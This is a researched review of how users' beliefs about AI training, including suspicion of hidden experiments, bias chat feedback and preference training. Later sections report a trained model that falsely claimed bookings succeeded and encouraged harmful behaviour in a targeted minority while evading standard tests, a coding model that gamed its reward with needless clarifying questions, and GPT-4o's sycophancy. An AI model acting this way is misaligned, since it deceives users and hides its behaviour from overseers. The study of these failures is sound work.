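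*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. Participants played 24 rounds, and in each they received an offer of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. In the training group, every round showed a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". In an experiment with 213 people, this group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 similarly. In the other experiment, with about 335 people, some participants learned that only other people would meet the AI they were training. They rejected unfair offers about as often as participants who expected to face the AI themselves.

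Rejecting an offer cost people little money. They received 5% of the value of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. The result shows that people will give up a trivial amount to influence an AI, but not whether they would give up a substantial one. Users lose no money by distorting chatbot ratings, so even this limited willingness may be enough for them to do it.

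In the 2024 experiments, participants who had trained an AI continued to behave differently when they came back to play again, even though they knew their responses would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit. If the same is true of chatbot users, a person who starts giving strategic feedback may keep doing so after opting out of training or after a disputed test has ended. But the participants were repeating an identical game, and nobody has shown that such a habit carries over to different tasks.

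Participants may not have been deliberately teaching the AI. The researchers didn't ask about their motives. Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* quotes Kool, one of the researchers, as saying that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The webcam picture might also explain the behavior, since the control group in the 2023 experiments didn't see one and people may stand up for fairness more firmly when they feel watched.

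Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate instinct from strategy by changing what the AI would learn. This time it would learn how to respond to offers that participants or other people would make in a later session. A strategic participant should therefore have accepted every offer, both to earn money now and to train an AI that would accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. Intuitive reactions may be harder for a company to deal with than strategic ones, since people may not stop when they no longer benefit.

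In these experiments, the researchers made sure participants knew about the training. Chatbot companies mostly explain it in settings and privacy policies, which many users don't read. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool made it optional to read how the training would work. Most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In another experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

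People chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Still, the result suggests that deployment data mix ordinary behaviour from the many users who have never thought about training with altered behaviour from the smaller number who have. The effect is probably strongest when the reminder appears at the moment of choice. ChatGPT's notice about "giving feedback on a new version" is much closer to the webcam picture than a paragraph in a privacy policy is. Users may therefore do more deliberate teaching when they choose between side-by-side responses than in the rest of their conversations.

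People who know about training can also limit access to works they have already made, make different ones, or stop making them, as *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* points out (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024). Those who do take part may want to teach the AI harmful behavior rather than fairness. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic posts, and its account had to be taken down within 16 hours (Treiman and colleagues, 2023).

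### Training a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) used a setting closer to everyday app use than the ultimatum game. They built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs, and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. They excluded participants for technical problems, failed attention checks and extreme values, which left 657.

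In the first session, everyone was supposed to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest read nothing new. Separately, half of the participants knew from the start that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed that the study was about the general population's taste in music. The songs were random in every group, so any differences in behaviour came from what people believed about the algorithm.

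Participants who thought the system tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons for an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. The group given no new information fell in between, about three songs from each. Expecting personal recommendations also made people more active. They liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped three more within the first five seconds, and clicked the player's other controls about seven more times.

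A company that collected these likes could conclude that one group was much more enthusiastic or critical than the other, even though both heard songs from the same random selection. Comparisons over time could also be misleading, because a news story or help page that explains which signals a company uses could change how often people press the buttons, with no change in the product or in what they like.

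Cen and colleagues argue that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers. Likes fell even though the instructions about listening time never mentioned them. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on the other controls, which the instructions didn't mention either. This rules out simple obedience, but not a more general wish to be helpful. A cooperative person who hears that an algorithm learns from listening time might reasonably stop using the buttons.

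One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people adapt to get better recommendations, information about how the algorithm learns should have had a larger effect on participants who were going to receive recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. Participants who expected no recommendations also changed which signals they used, perhaps to be helpful or out of habit from other services. Participants' usual listening habits provide some support for self-interest. Among people who used music services more than once a week, the prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest.

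Chatbot users have less to gain from this kind of feedback than Spotify listeners do. A listener who likes a song can expect similar songs soon, whereas a thumbs-up for ChatGPT is one of a huge number of signals that may influence a future model for everyone. Self-interest should therefore motivate chatbot users less, unless they think the chatbot is learning from them personally, as two of the people interviewed in 2023 seemed to. The ultimatum games suggest that some people will still give feedback for the sake of strangers.

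The people in the music experiment didn't need to suspect anything to give strategic feedback. They had a rough idea of how the system learned and used it cooperatively when choosing their feedback. A suspicious user could use the same knowledge to mislead a company, but in the records both would look like someone who presses the buttons unusually often or hardly at all.

Nearly half of the participants said in a survey that they also do this on real platforms. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the survey came straight after an experiment on the subject and suggested examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar ones. Some said they ignore songs they like so that the service won't play too many like them. Others switch to incognito mode to keep a passing interest off their record, or keep separate accounts for different moods, so that one person with varied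 tastes appears in the platform's data as several people with simple ones.

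## Test messages and invented identities in chat logs

Researchers in the chatbot and music-player experiments could link behaviour to belief because they chose what to tell each participant. A chat log contains only the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Many users in public logs are testing, provoking or deceiving a chatbot, but their messages rarely show whether they suspected a hidden experiment, and nobody appears to have published a count of those who did.

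Companies mostly keep their logs private, so outside researchers rely heavily on LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of about a million conversations each. People contributed to them for different reasons, which affects what researchers find.

### Where the conversations came from

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains chats collected between April and August 2023 from a free website that included Chatbot Arena. Visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side, sometimes without knowing which models they were. They didn't have to register, and the team published leaderboards to keep them interested. Someone who poses as a lawyer to see which of two models gives better legal advice is using such a site as intended, so a test message there isn't a sign of suspicion.

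For WildChat, researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to collect their chats. These users had more reason to bring real tasks, but some tested the chatbot too. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat's website, has an FAQ entry explaining why the chatbot sometimes mentioned GPT-3 when users asked which version it was. Those users may have doubted they were getting the promised model, or they may just have been curious.

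Everyone in both collections had accepted terms that allowed researchers to collect their conversations. People who worry about hidden experiments were probably less likely to accept, so both collections may understate suspicion. The collections are also old. The latest version of WildChat stops in July 2025, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two months before users began testing ChatGPT's safety router.

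The different purposes show up in the conversations. Liu and colleagues describe the WildChat conversations as longer, with more complex instructions, and the LMSYS ones as having more edge cases and badly defined tasks. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both collections, showed a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

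Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested whether such labels capture the whole difference. They trained a classifier to guess which of the two collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. On subsets matched for topic, task, type of follow-up and message length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. The users, models and dates also differed between the collections, so the purpose of the visit can't be the whole explanation. But a researcher can't estimate how often ordinary users send test messages just by taking the rate from Chatbot Arena and adjusting it for topic.

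### Praise, complaints and silence

The same praise can mean opposite things in the two collections. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests, giving higher scores to specific and demanding ones. Requests that led to praise scored highest in WildChat but lowest in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many came from the users mentioned earlier who praised a model to coax it into harmful tasks.

Praise is also rare. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, meaning they expressed no explicit opinion of the previous answer, while 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a sample the team read, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

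These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, who labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages. Part of the gap arises because they counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback. Their sample was also small, and nearly half of the messages came from the fifth turn or later. Still, if researchers' estimates of the share of messages that contain feedback can differ as much as 18% and 92%, they are unlikely to agree on which of those messages come from suspicious users.

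Some of the negative messages are complaints about correct behaviour. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases in which a user had objected to a justified refusal, and corrected the labels before training a reward model on 186,000 examples, of which these cases made up only 0.3%. With the correction, the smaller of their two reward models chose the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right. Without it, that figure fell to 28.5%, while accuracy rose from 72% to 97% in cases where the right choice was to help with a harmless request, so the model had learned to favour answering almost anything. A small group of users who probe a chatbot's limits and complain when it refuses could therefore make a model trained on their feedback much worse at refusing when it should.

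However, most complaints have little to do with refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before complaints as before other messages.

They also tested whether complaints are useful for training. A stronger model rewrote answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. They then trained smaller models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the complaint in the rewriting raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 5.8 to 6.3, but lowered it on a harder set from 52 to 32. One explanation they offer is that the harder questions already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those instructions less closely.

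Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame much of this apparent noise on the automatic judges that researchers use to compare answers. In real conversations, a large model fixed the user's problem 89% of the time if it saw the complaint and 70% if it didn't. A small model did so 53% and 26% of the time. When only the rewrite based on the complaint fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that rewrite in just 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The verdicts on what counted as fixed are doubtful for real conversations, where agreement in a manual check was low (kappa 0.24). But complaints also helped in a cleaner test, where the researchers planted the errors and the kappa was 0.81.

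Even an accurate complaint may apply to only one person. In the same study, a language model classified 47.9% of complaints as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. The rest were more like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan.

Silence is harder still to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates whether a user likes an answer from whether the user does anything visible about it, such as copying the text. Let $Y^*=1$ if the user likes the answer, $T=1$ if the user is disposed to act, and $Y=1$ if the company records a copy. A copy requires both, so

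$$P(Y=1) = P(Y^*=1)\times P(T=1 \mid Y^*=1)$$

Suppose users like half of the answers and copy 10% of those they like. The company then records copies for 5% of answers. If suspicion leads users to copy only 6% of the answers they like, the rate falls to 3%. The company would see the same fall if users still copied 10% of the answers they liked but liked only 30% of all answers.

### How common adversarial messages are

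Several teams have counted hostile or rule-breaking messages in public logs. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six collections, including both large ones. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searches the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M for particular kinds of wording.

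| Source | Criterion | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged | 54,427 of 1,000,000 | 5.4% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations in which the user's text scored as toxic | 110,229 of 2,224,629 | 5.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | User messages with wording typical of attempts to override the model's rules | 6,403 of 1,498,473 | 0.43% |
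| Zeng and colleagues | User messages with wording typical of false claims of authority | About 2 in 100,000 | 0.002% |

None of these figures is a count of test messages. A moderation filter flags sexual or violent content whether or not the user is testing anything, and it does not flag a polite trick question. Creo and colleagues classified conversations by toxicity rather than by the user's intent because they consider intent too difficult to measure reliably. The figure for false authority comes from a short list of fixed phrases, and only 9 of the 23 matches that Zeng and colleagues checked were genuine. The list would also miss nearly all staged personas, such as a student who pretends to be a tenant with a broken boiler.

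The rates also vary by model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users sent flagged messages in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, 5% of those with GPT-4 and 23% of those with Vicuna-33B. Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the variation in hostility between models to which users each model attracts, because the differences are already large in the opening message, before the model has answered. A company that releases a model with a reputation for loose rules could see more test messages even if its existing users behave the same way.

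It is hard to tell how many people sent the override messages. The 6,403 messages contain only 2,199 distinct texts, and the LMSYS release doesn't identify users, so the repeats could come from one person or from hundreds who copied the same text. Ordinary messages repeat too. When *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) removed recurring templates from 284,168 English WildChat conversations, 135,901 conversations remained.

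The timing of a message is weak evidence of the user's motive. Zeng and colleagues found attempts to pressure the model in 1.14% of opening messages but only 0.53% of second messages, which may mean that many users arrived with a prepared test. Insults and threats rose from 0.84% of opening messages to 1.25% by the twelfth. That looks more like growing frustration, though growing suspicion could produce the same pattern.

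The style of a message is even less informative. Creo and colleagues found almost no difference in measures such as vocabulary and readability between the conversations they classed as attacks and the rest. They also read some transcripts from events at the hacking conference DEF CON, where people had come to attack models. Most contained general-knowledge questions or tests of what the system could do. Researchers have learned more about motive by asking people directly. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on 28 interviews with people who attack language models, describes them as looking for the models' limits without malicious intent.

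Researchers often remove the obvious cases before they analyse a log. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, excluded WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. This is sensible for a study of ordinary use, but a polite message from an invented person would pass the filter.

### Labelling the purpose of a chat

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses labels for what each user was trying to do. Its 609 conversations are with Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female college student, which became hugely popular in early 2021. Fans posted screenshots of their chats on a forum similar to Reddit. Three Korean speakers had sorted the screenshots by the user's purpose in an earlier study, and Choi and colleagues dropped 30 that the three speakers had not agreed on.

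| Purpose | Conversations | Agreement between annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| No test, just casual conversation | 300 | 0.62 |
| Technical test | 109 | 0.51 |
| Raising social issues to see the reaction | 70 | 0.76 |
| Dating simulation, or "taming" the chatbot to suit the user | 59 | 0.56 |
| Hate speech or harassment | 51 | 0.55 |
| Extracting private information | 20 | 0.67 |

Choi and colleagues present the collection as a record of attempts to test a chatbot, but the annotators found no test in almost half of the conversations. They agreed least about technical tests, the category closest to the test messages that a suspicious user might send. They also had more information than a company usually does, because each post had a title in which the user told other fans what was interesting about the chat. People who post screenshots probably choose the funniest or most extreme ones,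 so the table is weak evidence of how often Luda's users tested it.

Choi and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the titles and conversations and asked it to pick the purpose. It was right 38% of the time, while answering "no test" every time would have scored 49%. GPT-4 tended to mistake casual conversation for testing, which Choi and colleagues attribute to its safety training. They recommend that developers of social chatbots judge a user's intent more from context than from the literal words. Current models would probably do better, but their scores would still measure agreement with the annotators' guesses, since nobody had asked the users. The list of purposes has no entry for suspicion, so if someone tested Luda because they thought its developer was studying them, the annotators would have had to choose another purpose.

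People sometimes state their suspicions on forums even when their chats don't reveal them. *RealityTest* (2026), which examines how people check whether they are talking to an AI, collected Reddit threads in which users of the role-play service Character.AI wondered whether real people were writing the replies. These users also have a reason to send test messages, but they are unsure who is answering and may not suspect an experiment.

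### One message, four motives

Suppose a chatbot receives this message: "I lost my job this morning and I can't face telling my wife. What do I say to her?" The story may well be true. If it isn't, the user could have had any of at least four motives for making it up.

| Motive | What the user is doing | What the account's history might show |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Checking whether an emotional message makes the service switch models | Questions about which model is answering |
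| Privacy | Asking about a real problem with some details changed | Details that don't match from one chat to the next |
| Fiction | Looking for realistic dialogue for a story | Drafts of other scenes |
| Professional testing | Checking how the chatbot treats people in distress | Near-identical messages sent many times |

A user's motive for inventing details determines what the company can learn from the chat. Someone who really lost a job last month but wrote "wife" instead of "husband" still needs good advice, so a thumbs-up from that person is about as informative as one from someone who told the whole truth. The novelist may give a thumbs-down to kind and sensible advice because it sounds wooden, and the suspicious user may not care about the advice. To estimate how many of its users are in distress, the company should count the person who changed a few details and leave out the other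 three.

A short survey after the conversation would help separate some of these. The company could ask a random sample of users whether the situation they described was real, altered or made up, and why. Novelists and people protecting their privacy have little reason to lie about this. But suspicious users might well think the survey is another test and skip it, or hide their suspicion, as laboratory participants sometimes do.

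Account history doesn't depend on honest answers, but it is easy to misread. Details that don't match can also come from two people sharing an account, and temporary chats may leave no history to examine. Searching someone's old conversations for signs of distrust is what a distrustful user fears. Outside researchers mostly can't examine account histories. WildChat has only scrambled versions of users' internet addresses, and after some filtering, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* was left with 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. One person can have several addresses, and a household can share one.

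A company could measure the effect of suspicion without identifying any suspicious user. It would show a random half of its users a message such as "Everyone is using the same model this week", then count conversations like the one about the lost job in each half. Novelists, professional testers and people who really have lost their jobs should be equally common in both. If there were 40 such conversations per 10,000 without the notice and 34 with it, the notice would have prevented about 6 per 10,000, presumably from users who were checking whether the model had been switched. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, the company would need about 160,000 conversations in each half, which is feasible for a large chatbot.

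The result would still be a net figure, because some users might send extra test messages to check whether the notice was true. A notice reading "We are not running any experiments" would be false, since showing it to a random half of users is an experiment.

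## Effects on preference training

Suppose a company shows the same two answers to many users, and 70% of them honestly prefer answer A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score should then be 0.85 higher than B's. If 20% of the users suspect a hidden experiment, the company may record a different result, depending on how those users respond. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how many chatbot users respond in each way.

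### What each response does to a score

The other 80% of users vote honestly, and their votes for A make up 56% of the total. Suspicious users who click at random add 10 percentage points, which is half of their 20%. If they vote against their real preferences, they add 6 points, because the 30% of them who prefer B vote for A. If they always reject A, perhaps because its warm tone looks manipulative, they add nothing.

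| What the suspicious 20% do | Votes for A | Score gap | Suspicious share at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly | 70% | 0.85 | Never |
| Click at random | 66% | 0.66 | Never |
| Reverse their choices | 62% | 0.49 | Above 50% |
| Always reject A | 56% | 0.24 | Above about 29% |

The last threshold depends on how clear the honest preference was. If honest users choose A with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of all users always reject it, B overtakes A when

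$$(1-s)\,p < 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 1 - \frac{0.5}{p}$$

For an honest preference of 55%, which is plausible when a company compares two versions of the same model, 9% is enough. The relevant figure is the share of suspicious users among people who vote on this kind of answer, which could be much higher than their share of all users. For example, after ChatGPT's safety router became news, suspicious users may have sent an unusually large share of the emotional messages.

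A reward model also applies what it learns from one pair of answers to other pairs. Random clicks mostly shrink the differences between its scores. But if suspicious users consistently reject warm answers, the model can learn to score warmth lower, even in a reply to a grieving person who suspected nothing.

If the company adds several scores together, shrinking the gap between two answers on one score can change which answer wins, even if that score still favours the right one. Suppose B scores 0.5 higher than A on a separate measure of brevity. With honest votes, A still wins by 0.35, and with random clicks it wins by 0.16. If the suspicious users reverse their choices, B wins very narrowly, and if they always reject A, B wins by 0.26. A company that only picks the best of several answers on a single score would get the same winner in all four cases.

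Users who leave cause a different problem. Suppose that 30% of users leave, that they would have chosen A only 40% of the time, and that those who stay choose it 70% of the time. The log says 70%, but the figure for the whole population is

$$0.7 \times 70\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 61\%$$

which is a gap of 0.45 instead of 0.85. More votes don't help. With 1,000 votes the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3, so the company becomes more and more certain of 70%. That is the right answer for the people who stayed, and it is only an error if the company also wants to know what the others would have liked.

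Some evidence suggests that dissatisfied users do go missing in this way. At Meta, Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of thumbs-down ratings was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 7% lower, after adjusting for first-day usage and other factors. This correlation doesn't show how many of those users were suspicious, but it suggests that later ratings come disproportionately from people who liked the chatbot to begin with.

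### Raters who vote strategically

Some users might distort their votes to get a model they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as a voting problem. Each of $k$ raters has their own taste and wants the final model to match it. A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can expect a better model by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do:

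$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(D_i^{\text{true}}, D_{-i})\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(D_i^{\text{false}}, D_{-i})\right]$$

Here $J_i$ is how much rater $i$ likes the trained model, $D_i$ is that rater's votes, and $D_{-i}$ is everyone else's.

One of their examples shows how a user can benefit from lying. Each answer has two abstract features, which could be directness and warmth. User 1 cares only about directness and user 2 only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 for directness and 0 for warmth. The company picks the answer with the higher total.

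| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1's real score | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| User 2's real score | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| User 1's score after pretending to hate warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

User 1 gets B, which they like better, and user 2 gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this kind of lie can manipulate two existing methods for combining diverse preferences. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the final model almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody really cares about.

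A strategyproof method, under which raters can never gain by lying, achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the satisfaction that the best possible model would give, where $k$ is the number of raters. With ten raters, it could lose 90%. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Roughly, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind of rule can be terrible for most voters. A typical case could be much better than the worst one, but collecting more votes doesn't remove the limit.

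A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule. Under this rule, the company would pick one rater at random and follow that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie matters only if the liar is picked, and then it gives them a worse result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) allows some manipulation but limits a group's gain from it according to the group's true share of the population.

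Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of users' weights instead of the average. Suppose five users give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The average and the median are both 0.4. If the first user claims a weight of −5, the average falls to −0.64, but the median stays at 0.4. This user can move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.4, which moves it further from the 0.2 they actually prefer. The full method estimates each user's weights separately and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic median that the uncertainty in those estimates allows.

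This leaves raters a small incentive to lie, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of votes from each rater, so halving it takes four times as many votes per rater. The guarantee also assumes that the company can adjust each feature of the model independently, which is doubtful for features like warmth and flattery. Part of the guaranteed limit on the loss in quality grows with $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, so the guarantee is weakest when many people cast a few votes each, as happens with chatbots.

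Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, suggest learning over many rounds which raters are accurate. Each rater reports a probability that the first answer is better. The company then finds out from customers' experience which answer they preferred, and updates the rater's weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1 - \alpha \times \text{average of } (\text{report} - \text{outcome})^2\right)$$

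The outcome is 1 or 0, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly raters lose influence. A rater who believes the probability is 70% can expect a squared error of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%, so honesty preserves more influence. Over time, the method does almost as well per round as always trusting the most accurate rater. Averaging doesn't, because it never adjusts raters' influence based on their accuracy. The test used randomly generated preferences, not real raters.

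Hao and Duan also prove that the median fails to keep raters honest in their setting. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the raters in the two settings want different things. In the earlier example, users care about how warm the final model is, while Hao and Duan's raters want their own report to count, so they have a reason to guess what the others will say and match it. A company has to know what its raters want before it can choose a rule that keeps them honest.

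Suspicious users often have no consistent goal, as when they click at random, or have stopped caring about the product and so won't mind losing influence over it. Treiman and colleagues' ultimatum game experiments also suggest that people who change their behaviour to train an AI may act more on intuition than on strategy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how a system combines their votes, but few chatbot users understand this.

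For other users, removing the incentive to lie changes nothing because they already report their true preferences. A user who rejects a warm answer because it seems manipulative is sincere, even if the suspicion is false. A user who votes for the worse answer because they want the company to fail is also truthful in the theory's sense, since the vote reflects which model they want. The theory doesn't cover users who leave, because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the population the model should serve.

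### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, gives the clearest public example of user ratings contributing to a bad result. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It said the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update included a reward signal from users' ratings and a change to how ChatGPT used its memory of past chats, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. As in the brevity example above, a second score can change the winner even when the first stays the same. OpenAI said the ratings likely contributed to the flattery but didn't report how much.

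The checks before release also failed to catch the flattery. OpenAI had no test for it that could block a launch. Its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, two days after the release, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

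In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This might not have helped. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that a version called "HH" internally did best in A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Return visits measure something longer-lasting than a thumbs-up, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

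Nothing in these accounts suggests that suspicious users caused the problem. If anything, users who distrusted the flattery and marked it down would have helped reduce it. The episode is evidence for a later step in the process, that ordinary ratings can change a model used by very many people before anyone notices the damage.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to offer an opt-in test phase for some of them. This would make those tests less secret, but volunteers are likely to be more enthusiastic and less suspicious than other users, so their ratings would have a selection bias of their own.

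Other companies now train new models on user behaviour much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, provided it passes a set of tests. In an A/B test, the method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by about 3%. At this speed, a news story that made users suspicious in the morning could affect the model they use that evening. However, Cursor needs large batches of data to learn anything, so a few angry users would have little effect.

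Composer also learned to exploit its rewards by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and corrected the reward. A suspicious user could easily have mistaken the unnecessary questions for probing.

### When training could justify suspicion

Training on approval might also produce the manipulation that some users already suspect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by language models, who approved or disapproved of its answers, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what these simulated users liked.

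In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds.

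The researchers then made only some of the therapy users reward encouragement. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At that level, standard tests for flattery and toxicity couldn't distinguish the trained model from the original. If a deployed chatbot behaved like this, a user who felt manipulated couldn't confirm it by asking friends, because the chatbot might treat them well. The company might also wrongly dismiss the complaint as an outlier.

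Two attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips.

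The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often in real products. The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers told them to, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. They argue that their results still matter if a small minority of real users give such feedback. This is plausible, given how OpenAI's users responded to flattery.

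These results suggest a possible loop, though nobody has observed the whole of it in a real product. Training on ratings makes a chatbot more manipulative, some users notice and become suspicious, and their response changes the ratings used to train the next version. Whether this reduces the manipulation or makes it worse depends on whether those users stay. Suppose 60% of users prefer a plain answer and 40% prefer a flattering one. If the first group stay and vote, the plain answer wins. If more than a third of that group leave, the flattering answer wins, and training makes the next version more flattering, which could drive away more of them.

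A company could create a similar loop without training on ratings. If it judges A/B tests mainly by whether users stay, as the forum argument about retention assumes, it will keep the changes that bring people back and discard the others. Over many updates, some of the changes it keeps will make the chatbot more useful, but others may make it agree too readily, avoid saying "I don't know", or suggest another question when the user already has an answer.

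The pressure from any one test is weak, because the company learns little more than whether to keep the change. Testing for retention also has a safeguard that ratings lack, because a version that drives suspicious users away gets a worse result, but this only protects people from manipulation they notice. Approval and retention can also favor different behavior. The versions Meta trained on heart reactions asked fewer follow-up questions and said goodbye more often, while a company trying to prolong conversations would want the opposite.

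### Deciding which raters to trust

A company could try to find unreliable raters and remove their votes. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several ways to do this with simulated users who labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were "helpers" who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls" of various kinds. The method that worked best against most kinds of troll trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the other labels, and removed users who disagreed with the predictions too often. It then removed individual labels that looked wrong from the remaining users' data.

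| Simulated trolls | Similar chatbot users | Error without filtering | Error with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often label at random | Those who click at random | 16% | 8% |
| Often flip the correct label | Those who reverse their choices | 31% | 12% |
| Call everything unsafe | Those who object to every answer | 22% | 10% |
| Write subtly unsafe messages and call them safe | Those who praise harmful answers | 21% | 28% |

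With helpers alone, the error was 4%. Filtering undid much of the damage in the first three cases but made the last one worse, and none of the methods Ju and colleagues tried did better than no filtering in that case. The methods also discarded a lot of good data. Against trolls who flipped labels, the method in the table caught 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. The training sets were small, with about 200 messages each, and a company with more data might do better.

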